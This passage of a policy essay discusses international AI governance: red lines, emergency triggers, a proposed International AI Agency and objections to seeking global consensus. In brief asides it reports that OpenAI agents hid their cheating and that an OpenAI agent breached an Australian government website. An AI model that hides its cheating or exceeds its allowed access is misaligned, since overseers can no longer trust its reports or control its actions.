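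The campaign endorses no particular red lines but gives examples of what they could prohibit, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt essential services. It argues that red lines are feasible because they are the least that rival states can agree on. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, make a similar argument based on experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Both signed the Call, and Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

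An agreed red line may achieve little, as one of the campaign's own examples shows. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, including China, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, but it isn't binding, and Chinese police still use AI to watch people on a huge scale. OpenAI's agents also arguably crossed the Beijing scientists' red line on deception when they tried to hide their cheating in 2026. There were no automatic consequences, because no government had agreed what should happen if a system crossed that line.

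Trigger conditions are meant to solve this problem by settling the response beforehand. Chatham House suggests that each government define conditions under which emergency powers would start automatically, subject to the courts. A government could then demand data from a company, temporarily restrict a system and contact other countries. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), a report on a London conference, describes how incident reporting and red lines could support each other. Reported incidents would show when a system was approaching a red line and provide evidence for setting new ones.

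A badly chosen trigger can be useless. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that were supposed to release money early in an epidemic. They paid nothing for a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because too few people had died in a second country. They paid out for COVID-19 only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. For AI, a low threshold would cause false alarms and a high one might be reached too late, so governments would have to rehearse and adjust the triggers before relying on them.

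Some campaigners want to stop development now, without waiting for triggers. Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead an international effort to prohibit superintelligence for the foreseeable future. He reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. His precedents are the 1987 nuclear missile treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has ratified. But the United States left the missile treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and few governments had thought chemical weapons very valuable. A moratorium would require countries to give up a technology that some of them consider the greatest prize in history.

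### An international agency

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall (2026), who both served on a UN advisory body on AI, propose a permanent International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain shared evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments that have few specialists, but it would not license every model. The agency would aim to reduce AI's risks and share its benefits more fairly.

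Chesterman and Hall would start with willing countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, along with scientific institutions and responsible companies. They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run but don't want either to delay the start. They see AI as mainly a problem between governments and private companies rather than between East and West.

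The IAEA also began with a smaller group. Eight countries drafted its founding statute in the 1950s, then brought in the Soviet Union, India and two others before nearly all UN members negotiated the final text. But the United States, the leading nuclear power, was in the group from the beginning. The International Criminal Court, a less encouraging precedent, opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia, and none of them has joined.

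An agency without the two leading AI powers would have no right to enter the laboratories that matter most. It could still have some influence if its members required companies to meet its standards before selling to their citizens. The scientists in Noema's article suggest linking market access to compliance, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. Companies would find it hard to give up the European, Indian and Japanese markets all at once. But market rules can't cover a system that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

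A new agency would also take years to set up. Participants at The Future Society's conference saw more value in strengthening existing forums than in relying mainly on new institutions. The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to, because Chesterman and Hall would build on the network of testing institutes. The institutes could develop a common reporting form and shared tests now, whether or not an agency later took over the work.

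| Proposal | Already tried | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues between scientists | Four IDAIS meetings | A regular role in talks between governments |
| Incident reporting | EU rules for companies; a US–China channel agreed in principle | A common threshold, and protection for those who report |
| Joint investigation | Nothing between rivals | Investigators from both sides with access to the same records |
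| Shared testing | Exercises among allies and between two companies | A test designed by the US and China together |
| Red lines | US–China statements on nuclear and military decisions | Limits with agreed checks and penalties |
| Treaties and triggers prepared in advance | National emergency laws not written for AI | A text that governments have agreed to keep ready |
| International agency | A UN scientific panel and a network of institutes | The agency itself |

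### The case against seeking a global consensus

Sceptics can object that the evidence doesn't justify this effort. Most AI researchers think extinction unlikely, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy. A worldwide campaign for consensus could also make a mistaken idea harder to correct. Stix and Maas acknowledge a version of this risk: people who quickly agree on one policy may stop the discussion that would have led them to a better one.

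This objection is strong against a moratorium, which would be very costly if the danger turned out to be small, but weak against incident reporting, which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Reports and shared tests would also produce some of the evidence that sceptics want. Governments can allow for mistakes by giving an agreement an expiry date or by scheduling reviews, as the Montreal Protocol's members did so that they could revise its limits as the science improved.

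Delay can also lead to deaths. Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency in poor children, existed in 2000. No country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Technical difficulties caused part of the delay, but regulation and organised opposition also contributed. If similar caution held back an AI-designed medicine, nobody could identify the patients it could have saved. The best way to reduce this risk is to keep the rules narrow. A general licensing system for AI might slow a hospital that uses AI to read scans, but a duty to report break-ins would hardly affect it.

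Consensus could also protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. Large companies can afford compliance departments that a start-up can't. Poorer countries have seen from the Non-Proliferation Treaty that a safety agreement can make an advantage permanent. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could make it harder for China to catch up. American leaders have given it reason for suspicion. Dario Amodei, for example, called for a slower pace in the same essay where he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

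Rules that apply only to the largest systems would spare most start-ups. Excluded countries would also need something in return, such as the shared regional pools of computer chips that participants at the Barbados summit proposed. Neither measure fully answers China's objection, because any limit on the most capable systems tends to preserve the current order. China would therefore probably want relief from American chip controls, but the United States shows no sign of offering it. Washington tightened the controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

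The most practical objection is that the world doesn't need to agree if the right few governments do. The United States and China have most of the computing power, and two governments can negotiate faster than 193. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. An agreement among a small group of democracies is another possibility. In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed a forum led by the United States, and Chesterman and Hall complain that his plan didn't mention the United Nations.

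A deal between two powers would probably do most of what a global treaty could to prevent loss of control of the largest systems. It would do much less about misuse, because anyone can download the best Chinese models, and a criminal can run one in a country that hasn't signed the deal. A bilateral deal would also depend heavily on two leaders, one of whom has changed his language about AI several times in a few months.

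AI incidents can also harm other countries, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia. The two powers could still start with their own channel and then open its reporting rules to every country, much as the superpowers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
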